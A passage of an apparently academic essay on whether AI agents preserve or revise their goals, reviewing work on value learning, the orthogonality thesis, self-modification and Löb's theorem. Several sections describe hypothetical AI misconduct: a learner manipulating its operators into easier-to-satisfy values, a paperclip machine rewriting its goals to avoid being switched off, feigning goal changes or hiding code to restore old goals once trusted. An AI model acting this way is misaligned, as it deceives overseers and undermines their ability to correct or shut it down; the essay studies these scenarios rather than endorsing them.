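She would ask her mother even if doing so lost her a point whichever goal she had, because she would get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. But asking her father loses her no points, so she would have done better to ask him by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if someone relabels its reward functions in a suitable way.

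In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, whatever the other thinks. The child then has an even chance of each goal whichever parent she asks, so Armstrong and colleagues call the process unriggable. It is still influenceable, because if her parents disagree, her goal depends on which of them she asked. Their chess example shows why influence matters. A coin toss decides which colour a program will play, and the program gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other colour wins instead. The process is unriggable, because the program still has an even chance of wanting White or Black to win. But it will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

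Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a parent on either side. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor", and the agent avoided them and went for the money. Its learning process gave each career a probability of ½ until it asked, so the money was worth ½ × 10, minus 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. Asking would have left it with a goal worth at most 1. The agent scored −0.1 by the reward function its parents would have given it. An agent that took their predictable answer into account would have scored 0.9.

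The same incentive arises when a machine learns from the people it works for. Soares worries that it might manipulate them into wanting things that are easier to provide. Designers cannot simply forbid it to influence people, because every question it asks influences them a little.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that uses counterfactuals. An agent told to maximise the reward that will be written in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

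Designers have to settle a lot before they can give such an instruction. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A designer who wants to remove the agent's incentive to steer its own learning therefore has a reason to freeze the rule.

### Values that the rule does not consider

A fixed rule also limits which values an agent can ever reach. An agent that learns by Bayes' theorem updates the probability of a candidate utility function u, given evidence e, as follows:

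P(u | e) = P(e | u) × P(u) / P(e)

If P(u) is zero, the updated probability is also zero, whatever the evidence. Suppose a third good, C, is the one that really matters, but the uncertain learner starts by giving A and B a probability of ½ each. It will interpret everything it sees as evidence about A and B, and will never value C. If it had given C a probability of one in a thousand, evidence a thousand times more likely under C than under A or B would have raised that probability to about one half.

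An agent might give some probability to every candidate set of values it can think of, but it may not have thought of the right one. London and Mohseni suggest a partial remedy for a similar problem with actions. The agent's list of options includes a catch-all for everything it has not yet considered, which it can later divide into particular actions. They borrow the idea from statisticians who wanted to leave room for new hypotheses. A value learner could include a catch-all for unknown values, but it would need to decide how probable they were and rate possible futures by a utility function it could not yet describe.

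The terms that define an agent's values can also stop matching its model of the world. Soares describes programmers who train a system to make diamond. They define diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four others, and their software looks for atoms in the system's model of the world. The system then discovers nuclear physics, and the basic objects in its new model are protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. It may fail to find any carbon, and would then be indifferent between all the outcomes its best theory allows. Its behaviour would depend on the tiny probability that carbon atoms are basic objects after all. Nobody has changed the system's rule, but the rule no longer does what the programmers wanted.

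### Whether moral evidence is about anything

The drone learns the customer's location from its phone call. The woman wonders how much a stranger's welfare should count, and it is harder to say what she would learn from moral reflection.

Suppose she plans to read two philosophers, one who defends favouring one's family and one who attacks it, and whichever she reads first will convince her for good. If she knows this, she is in the same position as the child whose parents disagree. She can choose her values by choosing which book to read first, so she can't find out which values are right by reading it. If she would reach the same view in either order, the arguments could at least reveal something about her.

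A moral realist would say that there is a fact about how much strangers matter, whatever she thinks, and that intuitions and arguments are evidence about it. To use this evidence in Bayes' theorem, she needs to know how likely she would be to find an argument convincing if its conclusion were false. She can check a thermometer against another thermometer, but she has no similar way to check her moral intuitions without relying on other moral intuitions.

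Or the fact might concern what she would believe if she knew more and had longer to think. Soares considers a machine that tries to work out such facts about the people who operate it. It might search for the arguments that would persuade them most, which could include ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Its designers could restrict it to valid arguments, but Soares thinks that any definition of a valid moral argument would beg the question. The machine could not just ask people which arguments are valid either, because an invalid argument might persuade them that it is valid.

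This is a problem for the idea that a person can learn her own ideal values. The woman's conclusions after long reflection would depend on which arguments she would accept, and so on her R. Each R corresponds to a different fact about what she would conclude, and she can't work out which R to use from any of these facts.

There may also be no true weight for a stranger's welfare. According to London and Mohseni, the philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent's values may conflict without any trade-off between them being uniquely right. Even then, u* would be a well-defined utility function, because Hibbard's observation about the sum holds whether or not P tracks any fact. So an agent could have a fixed rule by which experience changes its values, and a reason to protect that rule, even if it never discovered anything about which values are right.

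Armstrong and colleagues prove a result that makes the notion of a moral fact look even less necessary. For any unriggable process, one can invent facts about the world that would make the process uninfluenceable without changing the goal that the agent expects to have after any history. One example is the child whose parents answer independently. If both would say "banker", the invented fact is that her right goal is 1½ times the banker's goal minus ½ times the doctor's. If they would disagree, her right goal is half of each. When her mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, so they average out to exactly the banker's goal. But the child was surely not trying to find out anything like this. The mathematics of value learning can therefore show whether an agent has a reason to steer its reflection, which does not depend on whether moral truths exist, but it cannot show that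 reflection discovers such truths.

### Following what people come to value

Designers of AI systems can avoid some of these difficulties by using evidence about people. Hibbard designed a utility function meant to follow human values as they change. He asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and thinks later generations would likewise regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving our old values. His agent therefore regularly relearns what people value. It uses a detailed model of each person to predict how they would rate possible futures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the ratings. As one option for deciding who counts as a person, he suggests a consensus of those who counted at the previous step. Who counts could then change a great deal while the rule stayed the same.

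If Hibbard's agent rates a future by the values that people will have by then, it can raise its score by making people easier to please. If it uses the values they have now, it becomes a naive learner. Later updates would make it do worse by their current values, so it has a reason to delete the part of its program that makes the updates.

He resolves the dilemma by using the updated values but giving the agent no credit for actions that seem better only because people's values have changed. For each past action, the agent compares how two groups would rate the same consequences:

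δ = rating by people at a later time − rating by people just before the action

If people just before the action would rate its consequences at 0.4 and people a year later at 0.7, δ is 0.3. Under the strictest of Hibbard's three possible conditions, the action scores zero if δ is positive at any later time. The other two allow δ to be positive at times, one as long as its average is not positive and the other as long as its trend is not upward.

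The comparison does not account for why the ratings rose. If the agent gives people a sound argument and they then think more highly of what it does, it scores zero under the strictest condition, just as it would if it had drugged them. A vaccination programme that people disliked at first and later came to appreciate would also score zero, even if the agent did nothing to change their minds. Hibbard's agent can follow moral progress, but it may have a reason to avoid actions that people will learn to value.

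Hibbard shows that a designer can write a version of this procedure into a single utility function. His proof that an ideal agent does not modify itself then covers the whole procedure, including the filter. The agent's goals could change as people's values changed, but it would keep the filter even if a later generation thought it too strict. Hibbard has no such proof for an agent with limited computing power whose program other agents can alter. For that case, he proposes estimating the probability that the agent will depart from its designers' intention and minimizing it.

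## The view that rationality permits an agent to change its goals

Everitt and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether a rational agent has to judge the future by its present utility function. Some philosophers think an agent could give up a final goal without making a mistake in reasoning. Others think a sufficiently intelligent agent would reason about its final goals and would probably revise them.

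If rationality permits but does not require an agent to change its goals, it does not require the agent to freeze the rule by which it revises them. But the agent might freeze the rule anyway, unless it had some reason to keep changing it.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality is choosing one's ends for good reasons. A man who wants to lose weight but orders a second dessert every night lacks means-rationality. If he wanted above all to own more spoons than anyone else in Norway, one might doubt his ends-rationality, even if he pursued that goal effectively.

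The argument for goal preservation is about the means agents take to their ends. Bostrom wants it to apply to agents with almost any final goal, so he cannot assume that they choose their ends for good reasons. An agent that chose its ends this way might find the reasons for its goal unconvincing and drop it. His defenders therefore have to show that an agent that drops a goal fails to take the means to its ends.

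According to Southan and colleagues, it never does. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. If she does not press a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all Monday, doesn't press the button, and on Tuesday does something else. The argument runs as follows:

- Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
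- On Monday Marian has the goal, and she paints.
- On Tuesday she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal, so means-rationality does not require her to.
- At no time, then, does she fail to take a required means to a goal she has.

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They deny only that means-rationality requires an agent to keep its goal, and they do not predict that agents will abandon their goals.

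This is hard to accept about Gandhi, who would surely be making a terrible mistake if he took the pill. But Gandhi's belief that murder is wrong gives him a reason to refuse the pill whether or not means-rationality does. Southan and colleagues point out that Bostrom's thesis does not assume any moral truths, so its defenders can't appeal to such reasons. Marian's wall is a better test, because nobody thinks it morally ought to be blue.

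### Deciding while one still has the goal

The obvious objection is that Marian makes her decision on Monday, when she still wants the wall to be blue. She knows that it will stay half-painted unless she presses the button. Pressing it is a necessary means to something she wants at that moment, so she is irrational not to press it, even though she won't mind on Tuesday.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will later need. If Marian threw away her brushes on Monday night, she would wake up wanting to paint but unable to. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If she loses the goal, the wall stays unfinished, but she no longer wants to finish it, so she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

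This reply seems to me​an that an agent is irrational only if it fails at something while that is still its goal.

But people can be irrational without failing in this sense. Suppose a man wants his daughter to have his house after he dies and knows that he must sign a will, but he puts it off and dies without signing. When the house goes to somebody else, he is dead and has no goals. He was still irrational to put off signing. Southan and colleagues could answer that their exception does not cover him, because signing a will is not the same as keeping a goal. They would then need some other ground for the exception, since he too never fails at a goal while he has it.

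A dispute about how reason requires people to take the necessary means to their ends may bear on whether rationality permits an agent to change its goals. Suppose a student intends to pass an exam and believes that she must study to pass, but does not intend to study. On the "narrow-scope" view, reason requires her to study for as long as she intends to pass. On the "wide-scope" view, reason only prohibits this combination of attitudes, so she can also resolve the conflict by giving up her intention to pass.

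Marian would not violate the wide-scope requirement if she dropped her goal on Monday evening, because she would no longer have an end whose means she was neglecting. But she would violate it all evening if she went to bed still wanting a blue wall and knowing that she had to press the button. So the wide-scope view permits an agent to give up a goal, but not to knowingly neglect one she still has.

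Giving up an end is an option only for agents that can do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a man who can change neither his end nor his belief that he will achieve it only if he intends to kill his rival. He can satisfy the wide-scope requirement only by intending the killing. If people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing, which the entry treats as an implausible result. An agent that has locked its own goals is in a similar position, because it can no longer satisfy means-rationality by dropping a goal and can do so only by pursuing it.

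### What reason requires and what a machine will do

Even if Southan and colleagues are right about rationality, a particular machine may still protect its goals. Suppose Marian is a machine whose utility function gives 1 to a finished blue wall and 0 to anything else. If she is one of Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents, she rates pressing the button at 1 and not pressing it at 0, so she presses it. She would do the same even if rationality permitted her not to, because her choice depends only on those two numbers.

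Another machine might count a failure only if it has the goal at the time. It would expect no failures whether or not it pressed the button, so it would be indifferent to changing its goals, whereas the hedonistic agent would want to change them. Designers who need machines to finish jobs that take more than a day have an obvious reason to build the realistic kind.

The timing problem therefore doesn't undermine Theorem 16. It doesn't undermine Gallow's result either, because he found only a bias towards preserving desires, not a requirement to preserve them. On the related question of survival, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs substantial further assumptions to show that advanced AI systems would be catastrophically difficult to shut down.

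If rationality permits an agent to drop a final goal, it also permits the agent to replace its update rule R, even with one that serves its present goal less well. Freezing R is equally permissible. The timing problem, if it succeeds, shows that rationality does not require freezing, but it gives the agent no reason to unfreeze anything.

### Reflection on goals as part of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think that a highly intelligent agent would do more than pursue the goals it was given. They dispute the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity because it would escape human control and could have any goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

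Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" changes meaning during the argument. In the orthogonality thesis, it means skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game.

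Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program suppose it could work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. They see no principled reason why it could reach the first two conclusions but not the others.

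Their examples do not quite show an agent changing its final goals. The general still wants to win the war and has only given up a subgoal. The adult presumably cared about the child before the game began.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a statement is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent, for example, will be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go program can consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false, and a superintelligent program will recognize this. The program could also work out that the killing would violate the Ten Commandments, without giving that any weight.

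Häggström then applies the usual argument for goal preservation to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would nearly always keep the old one.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine could not see that, by some deeper measure, ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by that measure, so it would resemble the uncertain learner. On this account, any agent that changes its goals for a reason has been following a fixed rule all along.

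Häggström later concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which Lindenfors's question had put in doubt. One can always invent a deeper goal to fit whatever changes an agent makes, just as one can always make a process autonomous by adding a clock to its state. Describing an agent this way therefore does not show that it contains a rule for revising its goals, or that it would protect one.

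Dung's argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* does not rely on a hidden goal. He separates the ability to reason about morality from the motive to act on the results. A machine might write excellent ethics papers and know better than anyone what it ought to do, and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but changing it would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so the goal gives the machine no reason to change it. This is compatible with the timing problem, because an agent may be free to do something it has no reason to do.

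Müller and Cannon can point out that people sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones. Dung offers two responses. People's final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection does not remove. Hunger strikers can act against such a drive, but presumably still feel hungry. Alternatively, machines might differ from people. Designers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which can make a system very good at collecting almost any reward they choose. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earns points, and they did not stop as they became more skilful. Dung leaves open whether designers could also use almost any reward to train a machine to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

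Müller and Cannon's argument makes it plausible that a generally intelligent agent could examine its update rule and imagine a better one. But an agent with a frozen rule could do this too. To replace its rule, the agent would have to want the better one, and general intelligence does not obviously give it that desire.

### Working out what a goal means

An agent might have to reason about its final goal because the goal is vague. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers a machine told to maximise the number of paperclips. The instruction leaves unclear whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine that turned all the paper and all the people into clips would have defeated its own purpose. Programmers cannot settle every question like this beforehand, so the machine must learn what its goal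 is. Petersen holds that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it.

He sees a difficulty that he traces to David Hume. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, it must be relying on some further standard, and that standard looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. Häggström relied on the first half of this dilemma in his answer to Lindenfors.

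Petersen's solution is coherence among the agent's goals and beliefs. He thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, it rules out a goal that both requires and forbids very small paperclips, or one that requires paperclips made of a substance the machine believes does not exist. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge comes to value warm company more than money. This could be described as finding a better means to the happiness he always wanted, though "happiness" is so vague that it could hardly have guided him. Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between finding the means to a vague end and deciding what the end is.

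Petersen then tries to derive ethics from coherence. He argues that a coherent machine will want its later versions to share its goals. Because software can copy and alter itself, the machine will see no sharp line between its later versions and its descendants. By the same reasoning, it should take account of the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers, and eventually those of everyone else. Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just the search for coherence among all these goals. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical in this way at about 30%. He makes an exception for machines with simple goals that need no learning, such as making objects of an exact shape and alloy.

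Part of Petersen's argument depends on goal preservation. He discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen suggests that Hortense changes her final goals twice a week, and so violates goal-content integrity. If Southan and colleagues are right, changing goals is not in itself a failure of means-rationality, so Petersen would need another way to show that reason requires consistency over time.

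Petersen's machine could change its values a great deal, but if its standard of coherence stayed the same, its rule would be frozen, like that of the simulated agent of Beisbart and colleagues. Petersen does quote the philosopher Elijah Millgram's remark that coherence is itself a vague concept and needs specifying. A machine that specified it by the same kind of reasoning would change R as well as v, as the woman did when she gave consistency less weight, so its rule would not be frozen. But Petersen does not argue that a machine would do this.

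Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks that even precise goals are open to reinterpretation. Scientists define a metre in terms of light, a vacuum and a second, and these terms depend on theories that might be wrong. Someone who received an instruction today about phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to choose how to read it. Nobody could carry out the instruction as it was meant. One could instead ask what the people who wrote it would have wanted had they known modern chemistry, but that requires a way to extrapolate their wishes. Soares's diamond-making system faces the same choice when it discovers nuclear physics.

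Totschnig holds that a machine that reinterprets its goal in this way is in effect deciding for itself what the goal is, even if the wording never changes. The same would apply to an update rule. If an agent freezes the instruction "make your values coherent" and later comes to understand coherence differently, it will revise its values differently while keeping the same instruction. This would partly undo the freeze, but it would not give the agent any reason to want that.

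In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replies as a computer scientist that a utility function in a program is a measurable quantity, while a goal in the ordinary sense is more abstract. She finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that keeps a rigid definition of a paperclip, but she does not think this shows that one could not exist.

### Whether a goal needs a justification

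Totschnig has another argument, which he considers incontrovertible. A machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only because of some value or principle behind it, so it would ask what its own goal was for and adopt only goals it found valid. Totschnig considers four possible sources of value: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. Whichever is the true source, he expects the machine to change the goal its makers gave it.

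If this argument is right, the rule by which an agent revises its values could also change. An agent that needed a justification for its goals would presumably need one for that rule too, and would drop the rule if it found none.

Dennis asks how a program could represent the values that are supposed to do this. One possibility is a hierarchy of utility functions, with making paperclips near the bottom and serving humanity above it. Once there were enough paperclips, the higher function would select a new lower one. She expects Totschnig to object that the function at the top never changes, but she thinks many people would call such a machine fully autonomous. Some other AI systems represent a goal as a state to bring about, such as having enough paperclips, and need no final goal. But there is no widely accepted way for them to add new goals to the ones they choose from.

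Values could also take the form of explicit rules. Dennis describes a design for an autonomous weapon in which an "ethical governor" can veto a target if attacking it would violate the laws of war. Rules in existing designs generally restrict how a machine pursues its goals and do not supply new ones, though she sees no reason in principle why they could not. She does expect some machines to change their utility functions, sometimes deliberately, because they will reason with imperfect models and take shortcuts, which is different from changing a goal because they find it unjustified.

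Totschnig's argument also has a problem with the highest value in Dennis's hierarchy. If every goal gets its authority from a higher value, it is unclear where the highest value gets its own. If it needs no support, it looks much like what Bostrom calls a final goal. A machine might also conclude that nothing justifies its goal and pursue it anyway, as a smoker may agree that he has no good reason to smoke and still smoke.

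Moral realism might close this gap if, as Häggström points out, a sufficiently intelligent agent could also discover the moral truth and anyone who knew it would have to act on it. He is sceptical, but admits that his case against Müller and Cannon would mostly fail if all this were true. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only about 41% favoured internalism, roughly the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them, and about 45% rejected it.

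Even internalism may not help, since on Dung's reading it is a claim about which judgements count as moral. Internalists can accept that an ethics professor might say all the right things and be unmoved by them, and would deny only that she was making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

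Häggström also pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals, an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong. The path could end at almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, but all paths lead to the same goal if every intelligent agent must discover the moral truth and act on it. Such an agent might abandon an arbitrary early rule, but it would have no reason to revise the right standards once it had found them. It would remain open to revising its standards only if its path never settled on a goal, a possibility Häggström mentions in passing.

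## When agents have reason to change their goals or fail to preserve them

An agent that judges every change by its present goals will usually keep them, but it can sometimes serve those goals better by changing them. Bostrom lists four situations in which this may happen.

If other agents can see an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it until those goals change. An agent that nobody trusts could adopt the final goal of honouring its past commitments and let its partners verify this. Bostrom calls this social signalling. Other agents may also have preferences about the agent's goals, and it might change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. An agent can have a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become someone motivated by compassion. It may also delete part of its utility function to save memory, if that part will almost certainly never affect a decision.

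Deletion leaves less to delete next time, and an agent that wanted to become compassionate has no further reason to change once it is. These reasons run out unless no single change can satisfy the goal, as with the woman's wish to keep questioning her own standards. Reasons that come from other agents can last much longer, because the agent may keep meeting new partners and old ones may change their minds.

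Even then, R may stay the same. An agent that always adopts whichever goals would best serve its present ones is applying one fixed rule, however often its goals change. To change R, it needs a reason to revise how it will make later changes. It might have such a reason if its bargaining partners fear that it will drop its new goals as soon as they have kept their side of the bargain.

People also change their goals knowingly. Bostrom's example is somebody who doesn't much like children and decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Perhaps she wanted to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or perhaps she wanted the experience of being a parent and accepted that her goals would change along with it.

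### A promise that requires new goals

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine that wants only paperclips. Once it is about as intelligent as a person, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it would break the promise as soon as it stopped fearing them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off, so the change is an improvement by its original measure. Later it adds what the rest of humanity wants, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check its goals.

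Miller and colleagues also describe a game in which Alice can be nice or mean to the machine, which has promised to reward her if she is nice. To illustrate with invented numbers, the machine gains 10 paperclips if Alice is nice and loses 3 if it rewards her.

With its original utility function, the machine would withhold the reward, because it would get 10 paperclips by withholding it and 7 by giving it. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine gets nothing. Suppose the machine first adds a penalty of 20 to its utility function for breaking a promise. Withholding the reward would then be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the machine would give it. Alice foresees this and is nice, so the machine ends up with 7 paperclips instead of none.

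This works only if the machine cares how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its utility function. A machine much more powerful than everyone else has no reason to make such a change. A machine that could fool Alice would get 10 by only pretending to change. Everitt and colleagues' theorem excludes cases in which others respond to an agent's goals.

The goals that a machine adopts for strategic reasons need not be nice. For example, if two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents would both get nothing. Or a machine that wants paperclips might make itself hate green ones, so that future enemies trying to hurt it would make green paperclips and thereby serve its original goal.

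Miller and colleagues add that an agent known to be able to make itself honest will look dishonest if it doesn't. They count all this against the orthogonality thesis, at least in a strong version meant to hold in every environment, because a machine that understood game theory better would choose different goals.

Whether a promise requires new goals also depends on how the agent makes decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced. An agent following this theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Such an agent should pay Alice after she has been nice, because it would have wanted to commit to paying. The agent could keep its utility function, but Alice would have to be able to see how it decides. Miller and colleagues mention that the choice of decision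 theory probably matters to their examples, but they don't explore it.

### How firmly an agent defends its new goals

Once the machine has new goals, the usual argument for goal preservation applies to them. In the story, it eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to. It realises that its earlier self had a motive to hide a program that would restore the old goals once people trusted the machine. It remembers no such program, but its earlier self could have falsified its memories, so it spends a lot of computing power searching for one and briefly considers destroying itself to be safe. It defends the new goals at least as firmly as it would have defended the old ones, and must also protect them from its former self.

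This defence does not prevent further bargains. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each agreeing to give half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

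| | War | Joining the third machine |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 20 | 0 |
| Thumbtacks | 20 | 100 |
| Value by the shared goals | 20 | 50 |
| Value by the first machine's original goal | 20 | 0 |

After two changes to its goals, the machine that once wanted only paperclips now wants to get rid of them. It agreed to both changes, and each was an improvement by the goals it had at the time, so its values drifted without any mistake in its reasoning.

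When it joined the alliance, the first machine could have protected itself by adding a clause to accept later changes only if they were also improvements by its original goal. If it adds a similar clause every time, each new change has to be an improvement by every utility function it has ever had. Each clause changes R and can only reduce the number of changes that R will accept, so the agent may bargain for a long time but gets closer to freezing with every bargain.

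The clauses could also make bargains harder to reach, because a thumbtack maximiser will not rely on a partner that could easily stop liking thumbtacks at the next change. Miller and colleagues don't settle which consideration would outweigh the other.

Miller and colleagues consider extreme competition, in which many equally advanced machines fight over scarce resources, the slightly weaker ones die, and the machines fail to agree on limits. They predict that each machine would then give up almost all of its original goals in favour of whatever goals best influence the others. The survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function. If the best goals differed from place to place, one "meta utility function" might specify which goals to have in each environment. Agents would have adopted this frozen rule because those without it died. Miller and colleagues also allow that there may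 be no single best function, because a population could settle into a stable mixture of aggressive and passive agents.

### Small mistakes that grow

Goal preservation can also fail in an agent that has no reason to bargain. The theorem for perfect agents assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep Everitt and colleagues' model and allow four kinds of imperfection:

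- The agent may choose an action whose value falls short of the best by up to ε.
- Its utility function may be slightly wrong.
- Its beliefs about the world may be slightly wrong.
- It may discount the future too heavily.

Only the first kind can make the agent steadily worse. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. The value that the agent can expect to lose from step t onwards, compared with keeping its first policy, is at most:

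min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most that any agent could lose. If ε is 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, that maximum is 10. At the first step, the agent can lose at most 0.01. This limit rises to about 0.1 after 22 more steps, about 1 after 44, and the full 10 after 66.

This happens because the agent judges its mistakes by their value at the first step, when everything from step 67 onwards is worth less than 0.01 to it in total. Installing a successor that works perfectly until then and does nothing useful afterwards would therefore count as a mistake of less than 0.01. An agent that made equally small mistakes but could not modify itself would choose again at step 67, and would again come within 0.01 of the best available.

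The other three imperfections do not grow over time. An agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step can lose at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether at step 10 or step 10,000. Because it optimises this slightly wrong function perfectly, it avoids self-modifications that would score worse on it, and so has a reason to preserve the error along with the rest of the function.

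Tětek and colleagues prove what can happen in the worst case, and do not predict that every such agent will deteriorate. They also leave out people who might correct the agent. If the agent does care so little about the distant future, it has lost almost nothing by its own standards. The deterioration is a problem when designers care about the distant future and use discounting only because planning for it directly would take too much computation. Knowing that it makes mistakes might not help the agent, since it could make the same mistakes when thinking about them.

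An agent of this kind may fail to freeze its rule, but that does not make its reflection open-ended. R changes because the agent overlooks something or thinks it too small to matter, whereas the woman had a reason to give consistency less weight.

### The difficulty of trusting a successor

An agent could try to rule out such mistakes by making only changes it has proved safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that reason this way and build successors much like themselves, with similar goals. Proofs from true axioms do not add a new risk with each rewrite. If each rewrite instead had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the agent's goals, the goals would survive a thousand rewrites only about 37% of the time.

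But an agent that relies on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that relies on them too. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a default plan, such as doing nothing. It departs from the default only if it can prove that another action is at least as good. Suppose that it is considering a replacement that has the same default and uses the same axioms. The difficulty arises as follows:

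- The agent must prove that the replacement's actions will be at least as good as the default.
- It does not know what those actions will be, because they depend on what the replacement will observe and prove.
- It does know that the replacement will depart from the default only when it has a proof.
- To conclude that these departures will be good, the agent must assume that whatever its own axioms prove is true.
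- No consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself.

The last step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" for some statement S. Löb showed that the system can then prove S itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

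So the agent rejects a replacement that looks obviously safe to an outsider. It can't justify keeping its current program in this way either, because keeping it is in effect choosing an identical successor.

Fallenstein and Soares show that adding an axiom saying the successor's proofs are trustworthy can make an agent put off its goal forever, a problem they call the procrastination paradox. Their example is an agent that wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that somebody will press it later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory presses the button at once, because it can't prove that its later versions are trustworthy.

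The simplest repair is to give each successor weaker axioms than its predecessor. An agent can start with the standard axioms plus seven layers of trust, and lose a layer at each rewrite. This only postpones the freeze, because after seven rewrites the agent can't justify another in this way and must stop if it still insists on a proof. Fallenstein and Soares think it is more promising to use an infinite sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next about a limited class of statements, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time t" for every t. An agent could then go on rewriting itself indefinitely, though each rewrite would still have to serve the same utility function.

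Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same problem and another. It has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on without it, but it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, so the machine might happen to approve the best possible action if it carried on. Because it can't rule this out, Fallenstein and Soares' method cannot show that any rewrite is strictly better.

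Demski and colleagues try to avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by using probabilistic reasoning. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But this isn't enough on its own. Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system that was meant to avoid the obstacle but falls into the procrastination paradox. Demski and colleagues define trust as not preferring to modify another agent, or a later version of oneself, when given the chance. They then look for conditions under which an updateless agent trusts its later versions.

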